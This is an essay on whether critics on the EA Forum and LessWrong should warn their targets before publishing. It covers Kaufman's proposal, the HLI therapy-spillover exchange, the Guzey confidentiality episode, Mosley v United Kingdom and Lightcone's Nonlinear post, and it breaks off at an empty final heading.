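# Pre-publication right of reply: should critics on the EA Forum and LessWrong warn their targets?

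## What does the norm ask of a critic?

In journalism, the right of reply is the principle that people accused of something get a fair chance to answer. Since 2023, users of two online forums, the EA Forum and LessWrong, have argued over whether critics there should offer that chance before they publish. Under the usual proposal, a critic sends the target (the person or organization under criticism) a draft or a summary some days before publishing, so that the target can prepare a response. This advance warning carries no promise to change the text, and the critic still publishes on their own terms.

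The EA Forum, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to use evidence and careful reasoning to do as much good as they can. LessWrong, run by an organization called Lightcone Infrastructure, is a site for the rationalist community, whose members care about reasoning well and, in many cases, about the dangers of advanced AI. The two memberships overlap, and authors often post the same essay on both sites. Users vote posts up or down, and newer posts soon push older ones off the front page.

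Organizations in these communities have practical reasons to worry about a critical post. Many have small staffs. Jason, an attorney who comments often on the EA Forum, drafted *Poll*, a survey of users' views on advance notice, and gave its "ordinary" target about seven full-time staff. One respondent pointed out that replying is substantial work for a team like that, and that the person who knows the answer may be on holiday for two weeks. The organizations also share funders and recruit from the same pool of people, so a bad impression on the forums can influence the next grant decision or job applicant. *Who is uncomfortable critiquing who around EA* adds that in longtermism, the part of the movement concerned with the far future, many potential evaluators are social peers of the people they would evaluate.

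### Kaufman's proposal

Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing member of the EA community, set out the norm in *Run Posts By Orgs*, which he published on his blog on 28 March 2023 and copied to both forums. He welcomes criticism, and considers even a post concluding that an organization is completely incompetent a good outcome, because people can then look for alternatives. But he objects to taking the organization by surprise.

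The critic writes the post, sends the draft to the organization and names a publication date. Kaufman thinks a week is generally enough, and in his own messages he offers another day or two on request. If a key person is away, he considers it polite to wait a bit longer, and expects a more knowledgeable answer in return. If the organization keeps trying to push the date back, the critic has done enough and can refuse. If it asks for changes or tries to start a private argument, the critic can edit the draft, or publish it as it stands and continue the discussion in the comments. Kaufman also thinks organizations should thank critics who warn them, and should not guilt them into making changes or, in typical cases, press for more time.

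His reason is that an outsider often lacks an important detail that the organization could supply. If the organization first sees the post when everyone else does, it can drop its other work and rush out an answer, perhaps over a weekend, or it can answer late. If it answers late, some readers will have lowered their opinion of it in the first few days, and most of them will never see the answer.

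In the LessWrong comments, Kaufman described the case that had prompted him. A forum user had written about searching for the reasoning behind a $1.6 million grant by Founders Pledge, an organization that advises donors, and the post read to Kaufman like a corruption exposé. He thought Founders Pledge was right to answer fast, since many people would otherwise have come to a view that the post's author agreed was wrong. He then divided readers into those who saw only the post, those who saw only the reply, and those who saw both. Even if the reply gets as many readers as the post, and everyone draws sensible conclusions from what they read, the people who saw only the post are still misinformed. A reply that sits under the post from the first hour makes that group smaller, which a reply several days later mostly can't do.

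The proposal originally exempted only very time-sensitive posts. On 29 March, davidc objected on the EA Forum that it makes little sense to give an organization more time to plan when a critic already has reason to expect bad faith or retribution from it. On LessWrong, Ben Pace, a Lightcone employee who would publish the allegations against the organization Nonlinear that September, argued that frightened critics would often rather say nothing than contact the target. By early on 30 March, Kaufman had edited the post to exempt critics who worry that the organization will retaliate or otherwise behave badly if warned, and critics who have had a bad experience with it and want no further contact. His example was Zoe Curzi's account of her experience with Leverage Research. He assumed that Curzi had given Leverage no chance to prepare, and thought that was fine. He also seems to have softened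 his central sentence by adding "generally", which is missing from davidc's quotation of it.

These added exceptions are wide enough to make the proposal closer to a default than a duty. Both depend on the critic's own worry or reluctance, and the edit doesn't require the critic to show that the worry is well founded, or even to explain it.

Kaufman narrowed the norm further in the LessWrong comments. He meant it for members of the EA community who write about EA organizations, not for outside critics. For instance, someone had shared on the forum a Swedish newspaper's story about a grant commitment by the Future of Life Institute. Kaufman thought it would have been unreasonable to downvote the discussion on the grounds that the institute hadn't yet had a chance to respond. He also didn't think downvotes were a good way to handle violations by insiders. He wanted the habit to spread by example,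 with critics noting at the end of a post that they had sent a draft and organizations thanking them for it. The most enforcement he would support was Jason's suggestion that moderators pin a comment to posts whose subjects got no notice. He thought the same arguments applied to criticism of individuals, though he had not had individuals in mind.

Some supporters of the norm are less lenient than Kaufman about enforcing it. In a later discussion, Jason observed that nobody deletes posts for lack of notice, but that readers who think a critic had no good excuse can downvote the post or decline to engage with it until the organization has had time to reply. A critic who gives no notice therefore can't rely on readers being as lenient as Kaufman.

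Kaufman also left open what counts as "critical". *Poll* contains a usable definition: criticism that could reasonably be expected to materially damage a reputation if people read it without a response. Implying misconduct or a serious lapse in judgment qualifies, but mere disagreement generally doesn't. Jason excluded commentary on something the target had recently published, since that continues a conversation the target began.

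### The model case: household spillovers

Kaufman's example of the norm working well was a post from the month before, *Why I don't agree with HLI's estimate of household spillovers from therapy* (Snowden, 2023). James Snowden worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder, but wrote in a personal capacity. He disputed an estimate by the Happier Lives Institute (HLI), which compares charities by their effect on wellbeing. HLI had estimated the benefits of StrongMinds, a charity that offers group therapy to women and adolescents with depression, and had included benefits to the rest of the household. It estimated that each other household member gained about 53% as much as the person in therapy. With roughly five other members per household, this meant that about 70 to 80% of the total benefit went to people who had received no therapy.

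The 53% came from three randomized trials, and Snowden objected to how HLI used all three. Two tested programs designed to help sick children through their caregivers, which StrongMinds does not do. They also measured only one child per household, probably the member who stood to gain most, but HLI applied the result to everyone in the home. HLI recorded the third trial as showing an improvement in parents' mental health, but the trial's own table showed parents in the treated group doing slightly worse on HLI's preferred measure. Snowden's guess, which he called speculative, was a spillover of 5 to 25%. That would cut StrongMinds from about nine times as cost-effective as cash transfers to between three and six times.

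Snowden had sent a draft to Joel McGuire of HLI before publishing, though neither says how many days before. The post went up on 24 February 2023 at 18:18, and McGuire replied at 21:54. Kaufman describes the two as published at the same time, which is not quite accurate, but anyone who read the post after that could read both. McGuire opened by conceding that HLI had entered the third trial with the wrong sign. Correcting this reduced the spillover estimate from 53% to 38% and the comparison with cash from 9.5 times to 7.5 times. McGuire called the other objections "pretty reasonable" and added a table of non-experimental studies of how mental health spreads within families. These implied a spillover of about 20%, inside Snowden's range. Similar studies of unemployment implied about 57%, and McGuire was unsure what to make of the difference.

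Snowden had found the discrepancy himself and would have published it with or without the warning. Because of the warning, readers had a reply within four hours in which HLI traced the mistake, recalculated the result and said how much disagreement was left. HLI could hardly have done that on a Friday evening without advance notice. The exchange also went beyond what Kaufman asks for, since McGuire put the table together during a discussion with Snowden.

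It was an easy case, though, because the dispute was about published numbers, nobody had alleged misconduct, Snowden had already given feedback on an early draft of HLI's report, and HLI was willing to admit a blunder in public. Jason later recalled that in the disputes about HLI and StrongMinds, forum users had praised advance notice but hadn't blamed critics who gave none. He thought the conversations had been more productive when critics gave notice.

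### Raemon's version and Vaintrob's guide

The idea was older than Kaufman's post. The day after publishing it, he came across a January 2017 comment by the LessWrong user Raemon on *Building Cooperative Epistemology*, a response to Sarah Constantin's essay accusing the EA movement of having a lying problem. Raemon called running critical pieces past their targets "necessary, if you want a good epistemic culture", meaning a community with good habits for finding the truth. Raemon thought critics did not have to wait indefinitely, and that a week was probably reasonable.

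Raemon and Kaufman agree on the week but give different reasons for it. Raemon was mostly worried about the critic's mistakes. The target may have answered the same complaint before, or the critic may have misunderstood the target's reasons or be wrong. Where people are trying to coordinate on a project, Raemon wanted criticism made as accurate as possible in private first. That reasoning implies that the critic will listen and revise, while Kaufman is concerned with what readers see, and that concern is met even if the critic changes nothing.

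The same 2017 thread includes a slow reply from one of the organizations Constantin had criticized, Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities to donors. Its representative chose to answer on the EA Forum because it was the community's central meeting place, and acknowledged that the organization's policy of careful, considered responses might have come across as "radio silence". By then the argument had spread through several Facebook groups and forums.

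Lizka Vaintrob, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, wrote practical instructions for critics. On 13 June 2023 she posted *Productive criticism*, a list of tips on tone and framing, and promised to write more on the subject. She later published a step-by-step guide to running a draft past its target. It recommends that the critic's message include the draft and its main point, the publication date, a deadline for any comments the critic wants, and a clear statement of whether the critic is willing to revise. She suggests allowing a week or two, and advises critics to offer one specific later date at the outset so that the delay can't drag on.

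Vaintrob is undecided about whether critics should offer to revise their drafts, and she supplies a template email for each choice. In one, the critic says they don't expect to change much and are writing so that the target can prepare a comment. In the other, the critic offers to correct mistakes if they receive evidence by a certain date, and limits the exchange to one round. She had seen critics who were open to revising get pulled into long correspondence, and suspected that some never published.

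A critic can also contact the target anonymously, through a pseudonymous email account or a pseudonymous forum account, since forum messages don't show the sender's email address to the recipient. The EA Forum's *Guide to norms on the Forum* prohibits revealing an anonymous user's real name. This gives the critic some protection on the site, but none against a target who recognizes the critic from the details of the story.

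Vaintrob treats contacting the target before publication as a soft norm. The reasons she gives for skipping it include urgency, bad faith, likely hostility, and the chance that the target will press the critic not to publish. She urges contact more strongly when a post contains very personal information or something close to an unverified rumor. She also says the moderators will not ban anyone for posting criticism without showing it to its target. The moderators later recommended reaching out in almost all cases and offered to do it on the critic's behalf, but they were careful to call this a practice and not a norm.

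Elizabeth, a forum user who had been wary of the norm, tried it on a post that mentioned many organizations, and described the results in *Elizabeth's quick takes*. Elizabeth sent a fairly crude draft to 14 people and organizations, and 10 had replied by the start of the next day. Their replies led Elizabeth to remove at least two examples and clarify two others. The replies probably came faster than usual because no target had more than a few paragraphs to check.

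### Warning, fact-checking and approval

People on both sites often mean several different things by "running a post by" an organization. One is advance warning. Suppose a critic plans to write that a charity spent a restricted grant on something else. The critic sends the charity the draft a week before publishing it. If the charity has bank records that refute the claim, it can post them under the post.

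Adversarial fact-checking requires more of the critic, who must put the specific accusation to a target that may well be hostile, ask for the records, and weigh them before deciding whether to publish the claim at all. The critic needn't send the whole draft, but must read the target's answer, though they needn't believe it. If the target says the records exist but will take a few more days to collect, the critic may then face a hard decision about whether to delay publication.

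A right of approval would let the charity strike out the sentence or stop the post. Kaufman, Raemon and Vaintrob all reject such a right. When a LessWrong commenter objected to asking an organization what it would like edited, Kaufman replied that he was "100% not advocating that". A target can still come close to vetoing a post by repeatedly asking for extensions, so Kaufman and Vaintrob both tell critics to set a date.

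That advice works well for advance warning, where refusing the target more time only makes its reply less polished. It is less obviously right for fact-checking, where the extra days might show that the accusation is false. When Nonlinear asked Pace for another week in September 2023, it said it needed the time to produce evidence.

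## Does advance warning improve criticism or prevent it?

Kaufman's proposal was received much better on the EA Forum than on LessWrong. Within a day of its posting, a commenter noted that *Run Posts By Orgs* had 171 karma, the net score from readers' votes, on the EA Forum and 19 on LessWrong. A few hours later Jason counted 5 comments on the EA Forum and 69 on LessWrong, where many were objections. The EA Forum score later reached 281. One user, Lumpyproletariat, suggested that EA Forum readers were sick of watching people try to oust community members on flimsy evidence, while LessWrong commenters had waited for evidence and so had less to be sick of. That may be right, but different people vote on the two sites, and the proposal was specifically about EA organizations. The scores are weak evidence of which side had the better arguments.

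### A reply that arrives in time

Kaufman's point about missing details matters most when a critic disputes how an organization runs or why it made a decision, since anyone can usually read a published argument. Vaintrob thinks missing details fairly often make criticism of people's work somewhat misleading, even when it also makes a good point. One forum user described publishing a revision of an Open Philanthropy model without first showing it to anyone there. The post contained a coding error, and fixing it changed the conclusions dramatically. Someone at Open Philanthropy might have caught the error in a preview, but commenters caught it immediately after publication, so the harm was probably limited to readers who left before the correction.

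Kaufman worries most about readers who see only the accusation. One LessWrong commenter disputed his Founders Pledge example, saying that the post about the grant didn't read like a corruption exposé and that its author had only looked for a detailed grant report and failed to find one. Kaufman agreed that this was literally what the post said, and probably all its author meant, but he still thought that walking readers through a series of investigative steps would lead many of them to suspect a corrupt grant. If so, a post can mislead people without containing a false sentence, and a critic who carefully checks every fact may not notice the problem, though the target almost certainly would.

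The same commenter replied that the fault lies with the readers. Someone deciding where to donate $100,000, or where to work, ought to check back for replies to the accusation. If people judge posts by their tone, copy each other's opinions and never revise them, the commenter argued, the community has a much bigger problem than organizations being surprised by criticism, and should address it directly. The commenter wanted any norm of advance warning to be explicitly labeled as existing only because readers behave this badly.

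Kaufman answered that most of the decisions at stake are smaller and vaguer. When a friend asks where to give, for example, whether he mentions Founders Pledge depends on his overall impression from many things he has read. He has no record of where each part of that impression came from, and rereading hundreds of posts would be far too much work for an informal recommendation. This seems to me an accurate description of how even sensible people use forums.

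The commenter also asked whether people should show positive posts to an organization's biggest critics before publishing. Kaufman liked the idea but couldn't see how to do it. He wouldn't know who the critics were, and though he would trust Founders Pledge not to share his draft, he would trust a large unvetted mailing list much less. These practical objections are fair, but they mean the norm adds work only for critical posts.

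Kaufman thinks the strain on an organization's staff would justify a warning even if every reader were diligent. Another LessWrong commenter rejected this reason. On this view, a critic owes the public honesty and accuracy but owes the target no consideration, so there should be no norm that makes true criticism less likely to appear. Someone who holds this view should still care about misinformed readers.

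There is little direct evidence on whether warning improves posts. The closest thing to a test is Elizabeth's informal trial, in which 10 of 14 contacts replied by the start of the next day, more than half of them within hours. Only three had not replied by publication, seven days after the emails went out. One of those three, the careers organization 80,000 Hours, was the only one that the post mentioned negatively. Elizabeth was "very glad" to have asked and found the process easier than expected, but one person became anxious on seeing a paragraph full of notes about work still to do, and Elizabeth had a stressful exchange over an example that was going to be cut anyway. The trial covered one author and one post, which said little about each target and mentioned some of them favorably. It shows that a light check can be quick and useful, but provides much less evidence about what happens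 when a whole post accuses a single organization of misconduct.

### Critics who would rather say nothing

Pace objected that some critics never publish because they can't face contacting the target. He compared this to finishing a problem set at university and then being unable to bring himself to hand it in because he felt the professors disliked him. His more serious example was a hypothetical former employee of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022, or of its sister company Alameda. If that person had wanted to write, before the collapse, about being deceived by management, they would rightly have been afraid to contact the company first.

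Kaufman's exceptions cover that employee and don't require an explanation, but in practice a critic may still have to give one. Pace adds that frightened people are often afraid to say so. Under a strong norm, readers are likely to ask why a critic gave no warning. A critic who says they feared retaliation is publicly making a second accusation against the organization, which may be harder to prove than the first. If the critic doesn't answer, readers may take the missing warning as a sign of bad faith.

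Pace guessed that requiring critics to contact their targets before publishing would have raised the chance by about 40% that two public criticisms came out a year later or not at all. The criticisms were apparently of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety. He didn't say whether he meant 40 percentage points, and he offered no evidence beyond his own judgment. His figure also combines posts that are never published with posts that are only delayed.

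Losing these posts would also make it harder to judge organizations that nobody has criticized. Pace argued that you can trust your picture of an organization only if you think you would have heard any bad news about it. Public criticism of the two organizations made him more confident that he knew how bad things had been there, and that they had been no worse. If critics regularly keep quiet, a lack of complaints is no longer evidence that things are going well. For this reason, he said nobody needed to check with Lightcone before criticizing it.

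Kaufman replied that fear of this sort is rare. He said that most critics he sees publishing without warning either had no prior relationship with the organization or had one cooperative enough that sending a draft would have been fine. Pace still thought the problem extended to milder cases, because critics often can't tell how an organization will react, and finding out is stressful even when they are only disputing an estimate.

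Some criticism would be lost to delay rather than fear. Kaufman concedes that some people, himself included, are strongly motivated by being able to publish soon after writing. He wrote his own proposal in one sitting, and knows from experience that he doesn't always write a post if he has to wait a week to publish it. He expects the norm to prevent a few good posts, but thinks the better and less stressful replies justify that loss. Vaintrob adds that some posts might still be published, but in a worse form. Authors might ask insinuating questions so that nobody classes the post as criticism, or soften a draft until readers can't tell that the author considers a project actively harmful.

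### Whether the critic can count on good faith

Kaufman tells critics that surprising an organization would be good tactics in a fight, but that people within the community are working toward the same goals. Sarah Levin disagreed, writing, "Sometimes we're fighting!" She said EAs fight over methods, over values (such as whether to serve meat at conferences) and occasionally over power. Levin thought warning usually works well when the organization responds cooperatively and badly when it responds defensively, and that the organization is responsible for showing in advance which it will do.

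Levin would write to GiveWell, a charity evaluator, before criticizing it, because GiveWell has answered past critics with detailed technical engagement, blog posts celebrating them and large cash prizes. Levin would not write to the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which Levin alleged had once broken a confidentiality request to prepare a hostile public response to a critic. Newcomers can't be expected to know such history, and Levin didn't think they should have to trust an organization without knowing it. Levin also thought Kaufman was unusually safe from retaliation, because he knows many of the people involved and is married to Julia Wise, an influential community leader. Wise was also the CEA employee who broke the confidence. Kaufman mentions the marriage on his forum profile.

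The incident dates from 2018. The critic was Alexey Guzey, whose forum exchanges, including the apologies he received, appear in *All of guzey's Comments + Replies*. He had written a long attack on *Doing Good Better*, an introduction to effective altruism by William MacAskill, a co-founder of CEA, and accused MacAskill of misrepresenting evidence. Before publishing, Guzey asked Wise whether he could send her a draft in confidence, and she agreed. By her later account, he sent several versions over the following week. She saw 18 pages of technical material, decided that she was the wrong reviewer, and forwarded the latest email to someone on MacAskill's team. She had forgotten the request for confidentiality in the first email and didn't check. (In her first, shorter apology she said that she had shared the draft with MacAskill himself.)

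MacAskill did notice that Guzey had asked for the draft not to be shared. He later wrote that he had thought the damage was already done and started preparing a response, and he apologized for not ignoring the draft and for not telling Guzey that he had it. Guzey worked out after publication that MacAskill had seen the draft, because MacAskill's public reply answered a quotation that appeared only there. CEA's *Mistakes we've made* lists two accidental breaches of confidentiality by Wise, in 2018 and 2021.

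Levin's allegation is therefore right about the breach and about how MacAskill used it, but wrong, or at least unproven, about the motive. Nothing in the record shows that Wise forwarded the draft to help MacAskill prepare. Guzey later took a much darker view. Another forum user replied that Guzey had produced no evidence of deliberate wrongdoing, that good practice would have let MacAskill prepare a response anyway, and that Guzey had suffered no harm beyond the breach itself. I mostly agree, but readers did lose something, because part of MacAskill's reply addressed a passage that Guzey had already removed.

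Elizabeth, apparently referring to the same episode, called it an honest human mistake and thought that was the problem. Busy people in organizations miss things, and a critic who asks for confidentiality is equally exposed whether the recipient is malicious or careless. This is a better objection than Levin's because it applies to well-meaning organizations too.

The episode also gives a good reason to contact the target. Guzey had considered just emailing MacAskill a list of errors, but their number and seriousness convinced him that MacAskill was arguing in bad faith. One of his charges was that the book misused GiveWell's cost-effectiveness estimates. MacAskill replied that five GiveWell employees had read the relevant passages before publication and were happy with them. Guzey didn't think this settled the matter, but it was important, and an outsider could hardly have learned it without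 asking. MacAskill also admitted two mistakes in the book.

### What organizations might owe in return

Elizabeth complained that the plans for advance warning benefited only the target while the critic did all the extra work. Organizations respond quickly to a polished public post, and perhaps to a polished draft, but Elizabeth had not found them quick or reliable at answering simple questions that might lead to criticism. A critic would much rather learn that a concern is baseless before putting 30 hours into a careful post. Elizabeth wanted organizations, especially large ones, to commit publicly to answering early questions, and to mention that commitment whenever they ask critics for notice. Elizabeth acknowledged that the complaint might be out of date, since many of the organizations had become more professional.

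Kaufman replied that critics already benefit from the arrangement. Their posts become more accurate, which matters because readers who spot a small error will distrust the rest. Critics who want the public to get a balanced view can have the target's response appear alongside their criticism. They also get some protection from defamation suits, because he thought the community would generally find it unacceptable for an organization to sue after declining a chance to correct the draft. He was less sure about a duty to answer questions, because many take far more effort to answer than to ask, whereas a finished draft at least shows that the critic cares about the answer.

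Elizabeth answered that early replies would achieve the same accuracy with much less effort, and that if large organizations already receive too little criticism, making it harder will leave the public with a less balanced view. I think Elizabeth has the stronger argument on ordinary factual disputes. Kaufman's test of seriousness requires a lot of work, and an organization could ask for a paragraph of explanation instead of a finished post. But early questions would not help Pace's frightened critic, who would reveal an interest in the subject weeks sooner.

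### A break-even calculation

An invented example shows how much depends on the number of posts lost. Suppose that without any duty to warn, critics would publish 100 posts, each worth one unit to readers. The duty stops a share *p* of them and makes each of the others more valuable by a fraction *g*. The total value changes from 100 to 100 × (1 − *p*)(1 + *g*), so the duty pays only when

*g* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

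If *p* is 40%, only 60 of every 100 posts remain, and each has to be about 67% better to make up for the missing ones. If *p* is 5%, an improvement of about 5% is enough. The 40% comes from Pace's guess about two particular testimonies, not about posts in general. The 5% stands in for Kaufman's "few good posts", since he gave no figure.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that all posts are equally valuable. If the posts that disappear are worth *v* times as much as the others, the threshold becomes *pv* / (1 − *p*). Suppose the duty stops only 5% of posts, but those posts would have exposed serious misconduct and are each worth ten times an ordinary post. The remaining posts would then have to improve by about 53%. If the lost posts are mostly false accusations that would have done net harm, *v* is negative and the duty is beneficial even if it doesn't improve the remaining posts.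 The calculation also leaves out delay. Jason observed that people care less about a critical reaction that arrives eight days after the statement it criticizes, so a delayed post can lose much of its value even if it is eventually published.

I suspect this explains a good part of the disagreement. Kaufman has in mind posts like Snowden's about therapy estimates, where few critics would be put off and the target's answer adds a lot. Pace is thinking of former employees and other insiders, for whom *p* is higher and *v* probably is too. Each could be right about his own kind of post. The hard cases are serious accusations by frightened people, because mistakes in these posts are also unusually damaging, so checking with the target might improve the post a great deal. Pace's own investigation of Nonlinear was one of these cases, because the former employees were afraid.

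### When a court considered a compulsory warning

The European Court of Human Rights examined a legal duty to warn in *Mosley v United Kingdom*, decided on 10 May 2011. The *News of the World*, a British tabloid, had published articles, photographs and secretly recorded video of Max Mosley's sexual activities, which it claimed had a Nazi theme. An English judge found no Nazi element and no public interest in the story, and awarded Mosley £60,000. Mosley argued that damages after publication were not enough, and that the law should require newspapers to notify people before publishing private information about them, so that they could ask a court for an injunction.

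The Court called the newspaper's conduct a flagrant and unjustified invasion of Mosley's private life, but ruled unanimously against him. It gave states wide latitude in balancing privacy against free expression, and noted that Mosley had not named any country that required newspapers to give notice before publishing such stories. It also doubted that the requirement would work. Everyone accepted that there would have to be an exception for stories in the public interest. The Court thought a newspaper's reasonable belief in that interest would have to be enough, even if the belief later proved wrong, because otherwise editors would hold back legitimate stories. With that exception, the *News of the World* would probably have relied on the story's supposed Nazi theme and published without notice anyway.

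Penalties raised a similar difficulty. A newspaper could treat a modest fine as a business expense, while punitive fines or criminal sanctions might work but would also frighten political reporters and investigative journalists. The Court said it had to consider those reporters too, however strong Mosley's own case was.

The forums face a weaker version of both problems. A careless critic can claim to fear retaliation, but demanding proof would deter the people whom the exemption for such fears is meant to protect. Heavy downvoting would enforce the norm better than a pinned comment, but it would also silence more people. The comparison has limits, since Mosley was trying to keep private matters out of print and notice would have given him a realistic chance of blocking the story, whereas a charity that receives a draft under Kaufman's norm gets time to write a comment.

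The Court also didn't say that warning people was a bad idea. Shortly before, a British parliamentary committee had rejected a legal requirement but recommended adding to the press's own code that journalists should normally notify their subjects, with an exception for the public interest. Kaufman's eventual proposal is quite close to this.

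## Should Lightcone have waited before publishing about Nonlinear?

Nonlinear is a small organization that Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz founded in 2021. It turns forum posts into podcasts, runs writing prizes, and made emergency grants after FTX collapsed. In 2022 two people, known by the pseudonyms Alice and Chloe, lived and traveled with Woods, Spartz and Spartz's brother Drew while working with the organization. They later described low pay, isolation, financial dependence and intimidation. Nonlinear disputes most of this. Whether they were mistreated is a separate question from whether Ben Pace gave Nonlinear a fair chance to respond before he published.

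### From a one-paragraph warning to an exposé

Pace decided who could visit Lightcone's offices. When Woods and Drew Spartz applied in early 2023, a contact told him about unhappy former employees. He let them visit but told Woods the report worried him. On 7 March, during the visit, someone else in the office raised the same concern. Pace drafted a one-paragraph warning for an office chat channel, saying he took the reports seriously but couldn't vouch for them. The person asked him not to post it or speak to Woods, because a friend feared reprisals. Pace held back the warning but insisted on hearing Woods's side, and they talked privately for 30 to 40 minutes that day.

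The project grew because Alice and Chloe expected readers to dismiss a weak accusation, which would leave the two of them exposed for nothing. Pace concluded that people would take the claims seriously only if he vouched for them, and he couldn't do that without investigating.

| Date (2023) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7 March | Pace hears the second warning and talks with Woods. |
| 3 April | He plans to question both sides, check the facts and publish statements from everyone involved. |
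| 15 June | He finishes a first draft, which overlaps with the final post by about 40%. |
| 30 August | Alice and Chloe consent in writing to publication. |
| 1 September | Pace tells Nonlinear that he intends to publish. |
| 3–4 September | He sends a list of concerns and talks with the three founders for about three hours. Nonlinear asks for a week to gather evidence. |
| 5–6 September | Nonlinear sees the draft and threatens to sue for libel. Spencer Greenberg, a long-standing community member, also gets a copy and reports errors. |
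| 7 September | Pace publishes, two hours after Greenberg sends him screenshots about one of the claims. |
| 11 September | Nonlinear says that it disputes 85 claims. |
| 15 September | Pace announces that he has finished investigating. |
| 12 December | Nonlinear publishes a long rebuttal. |

Pace estimated in *Sharing Information About Nonlinear* that the work had taken 100 to 200 hours, and a week later he put it at about 320. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone with him, later said the whole office had spent close to 1,000 hours.

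### How much notice Nonlinear had

Accounts of how much notice Nonlinear received differ because they count from different events. Jeff Kaufman, who reconstructed the timeline that December, counted three days from when Nonlinear received the first list of claims to publication, and 21 hours from when it first saw the draft, which contained further accusations. In a hypothetical version of the case, later written for a panel of journalists, the target had seven days' notice of both the plan to publish and the key claims.

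In *All of Ben Pace's Comments + Replies*, Pace wrote that he had told Nonlinear about the planned post only "on Friday", which must mean 1 September, and that he published a week after getting consent on Wednesday 30 August. That puts publication on Wednesday 6 September in California. Others give the 7th, probably because of the time difference. So Nonlinear knew about five days ahead that a post was coming, about three days ahead what it would mostly contain, and less than a day ahead what was actually in it. The seven days in the hypothetical are too generous to Lightcone. Habryka himself spoke of four days and one day when arguing about the case in December.

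### Why Lightcone refused the extra week

Pace had committed to keeping the investigation from Nonlinear because many of the people he interviewed were afraid of retaliation, and he believed they wouldn't have given him evidence otherwise. Alice and Chloe both told him they feared professional and personal reprisals, and showed him texts that he found convincing. Nonlinear's rebuttal gives this some support. It paraphrases a message in which Woods told Alice to stop attacking her, and warned that if Woods had to defend herself by telling the truth, it would end Alice's career. A source who had received that message would have had reason to be nervous, whoever was in the right, though Nonlinear regards it as a fair warning to someone spreading falsehoods.

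This explains the months of secrecy better than the refusal to wait another week, since Nonlinear knew about the post by then. The argument for speed has to be that sources are in the most danger between warning and publication, when the target knows what is coming and the public doesn't. In an exchange on LessWrong, a defender of Lightcone raised the risk that Nonlinear would use the time to pressure witnesses into silence. A critic replied that the witnesses had already talked, and that Pace could publish no matter what Nonlinear did. But Pace had waited for Alice and Chloe's consent, so pressure on either of them could still have stopped the post or removed much of its content.

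Lightcone had also promised its sources a publication date. An intermediary had told Pace in March that the two sources really didn't want to be taken by surprise. Keeping to the promised date would avoid surprising them, but so would postponing it, as long as Pace told them.

Habryka replied to Greenberg under the post in September. According to a later critic's summary, he called the threat to sue an attempt at intimidation that justified releasing everything at once, and thought it unreasonable to ask Lightcone for another 40 hours of work. Forty hours is a lot for a small team, but it is about an eighth of the time Pace had already spent and about 4% of the office's total. Elsewhere, Habryka argued that the case fell under the exceptions to Kaufman's norm for critics who fear retaliation, and that the sources wanted the matter over with.

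Pace generally thought people should share serious and credible accusations "early and fast". He had in mind FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried, because several people had known of serious accusations against him while he was still a fairly minor figure. Pace also said he would rather publish a terrible accusation at 25% confidence, and state that number, than wait until he reached 90%. Someone with this view will see much less point in another week of checking than someone who thinks a publisher is responsible for every claim they repeat.

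### The case that they should have waited

The most detailed criticism came from TracingWoodgrains, a law student who works for a podcast and had never heard of Nonlinear or Pace before 13 December. In a long post on both forums six days later, TracingWoodgrains pointed out that most of the alarming events had happened where only five people were present. Pace had questioned two of them at length over months, but he put the accusations to the other three in a single call, with a publication date already set. Outsiders could tell him little about what happened inside the house, however many hours he spent on them.

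Pace spoke with Woods in March, which TracingWoodgrains overlooked in accusing Lightcone of "diligently avoiding" the three founders. Woods told him that Alice was untrustworthy and gave her own account of the pay and the living arrangements. But Pace didn't yet know the detailed allegations, so Woods couldn't answer them.

Pace could have avoided some mistakes by asking Nonlinear a single question about each. He wrote that, as he understood it, Nonlinear had employed about seven staff and interns in total. Nonlinear says the number was 21, and later told Habryka it was 23, including 11 unpaid volunteers and an unspecified number of contractors. The figure depends on whom you count and hardly matters to the allegations, but Nonlinear could have explained this in an email.

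The dispute about vegan food is more revealing. Alice was vegan, and had been ill with COVID while abroad with the founders. Pace wrote that none of the people she was staying with "was willing to go out and get her vegan food", and that she barely ate for two days and eventually gave up being vegan. He added in brackets that Nonlinear disputed this and said it had bought her vegan burgers, and that Alice denied receiving any. (TracingWoodgrains quoted the accusation without the bracketed note.)

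Nonlinear says that the founders, who were ill or injured themselves, offered to cook the vegan food in the house and then went out and bought more, and it has messages to support this. Pace had Nonlinear's denial before publication, and Greenberg sent him screenshots two hours beforehand. A member of Nonlinear's team acknowledged in *When might we see a more detailed response from Nonlinear?* that Pace had seen only this first set, in which the founders said they were going to get her food. Woods posted fuller screenshots after publication. Habryka said these changed his mind and later agreed that the claim as written was substantially incorrect.

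TracingWoodgrains goes slightly too far in saying that Pace had enough information to know the sentence was false, because messages promising food don't prove that anyone delivered it. But the messages count against the claim that nobody was *willing*, which Pace had stated as fact rather than attributing it to Alice. He could have changed it to "Alice says that nobody was willing", or cut the sentence, in a minute or less. Lightcone treated two hours as too little time to change the post, and readers remembered the story as one of the ugliest in the post.

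Other claims did need more time. Pace wrote that Chloe's pay had been agreed verbally at the equivalent of about $75,000 a year, of which she received only $1,000 a month in cash. Nonlinear says it had a written contract and recorded interviews showing that the agreement was for $1,000 a month plus expenses, and that it told Pace so before he published. He could have asked Chloe for any written agreement months earlier without alerting Nonlinear. In his closing notes, he admitted that he had been unsure whether it was appropriate to ask Alice and Chloe to search through old texts and emails. His hesitation was considerate, but it left Nonlinear as the main source of documents that might contradict their accounts.

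Nonlinear also says that Pace "refused to look" at its evidence. By Nonlinear's own account he had looked at some of it, so it would be more accurate to say that he refused to wait for the rest. It is doubtful that a week would have produced much, since Nonlinear took more than three months to publish its rebuttal. Habryka suspected at the time that the legal threat was a bluff. A short extension would have been an easy way to find out whether Nonlinear was also bluffing about the evidence it had promised.

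TracingWoodgrains gave Lightcone little chance to respond in turn. Pace and Habryka heard that the post was coming, but Habryka saw only a section about an unrelated dispute. He found one error in it, which TracingWoodgrains corrected. Habryka complained that he could have rebutted one or two claims in the rest of the post. Several commenters thought it odd to demand patience from Pace and then publish before he had answered the rebuttal. TracingWoodgrains replied that the post criticized Lightcone's process, and that this criticism didn't depend on what the remaining facts turned out to be.

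### Three journalists and a hypothetical

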